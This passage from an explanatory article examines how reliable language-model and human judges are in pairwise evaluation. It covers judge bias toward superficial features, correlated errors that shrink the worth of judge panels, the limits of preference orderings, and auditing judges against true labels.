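| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 70% |

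PRePair removed most of the disadvantage on misleading pairs for the weaker judges, but two of the four judges did slightly worse on ordinary pairs. It needs an extra analysis of each answer, though a developer can reuse that analysis in later comparisons. Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer and then chose it anyway.

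The disadvantage of comparing shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and current models are stronger. But stronger models still favour superficial features to some extent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured bias towards answers with meaningless padding at 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax.

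There is less evidence about people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) states that length and tone sway people more when they compare answers than when they score them separately, but the human research it cites dates from 1976. It also cites work in which separate scoring was more vulnerable to some adversarial answers than comparison was. Price predictions have no length or tone, so these cues matter mainly when judges compare texts.

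### Panels that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

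k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

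Asking one model to vote repeatedly is worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the same formula, nine votes from a Qwen3 model are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes, and nine from MiniMax to about 1.4.

Kohli's calculation for human annotators gives between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so their errors overlapped less. But the annotators' own majority defined the correct answer, so the calculation can't detect a mistake that most of them share.

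### Groups that keep disagreeing

More answers also don't resolve every disagreement between people. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, each expert compared 612 pairs among 50 paintings for every aspect, which should cancel most of that expert's random errors. But an individual expert's ranking matched the group's order on only 78.7% of pairs, compared with 69.4% for rankings based on ratings. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in taste.

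When two groups of judges hold different beliefs, the result of a search depends on how many judges from each group take part. Suppose 60% of managers believe that buyers would pay $41,000 for a car and 40% believe $47,000. With judge noise of $2,000 and options $10,000 apart, the search returns about $42,500, where the answers split evenly, although neither group believes in that price. If the proportions are reversed, it returns about $45,500 with the same reported confidence.

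Weighting judges by reliability can amplify a shared bias, because a minority that disagrees with the emerging order looks unreliable even if it is right. Labels can show who is right about car prices, but paintings may have no correct order, in which case a developer has to decide whose taste the model should follow.

### What an ordering omits

Even when judges are unbiased, their comparisons don't show how much better one option is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum proved that no method that uses only orderings can always find the model a person prefers. Suppose model A gives better medical advice and model B has better style, but they are otherwise identical. One person cares more about the advice and another cares more about the style, but both choose the same response for each prompt. Any method that uses only their choices therefore returns the same model for both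 people, which is wrong for one of them.

The theorem matters less when one model is best on every item, as Cao and Bayati assume of the true coefficients. But if the first stage has missed a relevant feature, every available model may be better on some items and worse on others. Cao and Bayati's language-model judges also voted on eight campaigns at a time, and each campaign counted equally. If one version of the model has a squared error 0.1 lower than another's on five campaigns and 1 higher on the other three, it wins the vote 5 to 3 even though its total squared error is 2.5 higher. The simulated judge didn't have this problem because it compared average squared errors.

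Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this, because how often people choose an option reflects how obvious a difference is, not how important it is. Nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but they would also choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one. Most preference datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they can't show how often people would choose each option.

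Their remedy is to train on what people say they would pay for the better response, using more than 25,000 such amounts from five people. In the first of three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone.

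The gains in ordinary chatbot training were smaller. The version trained on amounts gave the preferred response about as often as the other version (51.6% versus 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated amount widened the difference to 56.7% versus 52.8%. The version trained on amounts did worse when responses differed only in style, at 55.6% versus 66.7%. It won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 3.8% for the other version, so both models remained weak. Nobody paid the amounts they stated, and people who share a bias about which response is better would probably also share it when naming a price.

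### Checking judges against true labels

Adding ratings from the same judges doesn't remove a shared bias either. Zhao and colleagues note that the ratings they used as anchors give a scale the experts agree on, not a universal one. If all five experts overrate the same style, the anchors contain the same error.

To detect a shared bias, the developer needs true labels that weren't used to fit the model. If the corrected model's predictions are all 0.5 too high and the label noise has a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 400 of these labels for the bias to be twice the standard error of its estimate.

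Whether the bias is worth correcting depends on how simple it is. If the labels have noise σ, estimating one constant offset to within ε takes about σ²/ε² labels. If the judges are wrong about all s coefficients in unrelated ways, estimating the bias takes about s · σ²/ε² labels, which would be enough to estimate the coefficients without any comparisons. For σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and s = 10, the offset takes about 100 labels and the biases in the coefficients take about 1,000. Kohli cites a related limit that Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 for language models that evaluate other models. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

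The audit should include items on which the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. Someone who checked only the 681 disputed items would have missed about a tenth of the panel's 280 errors.
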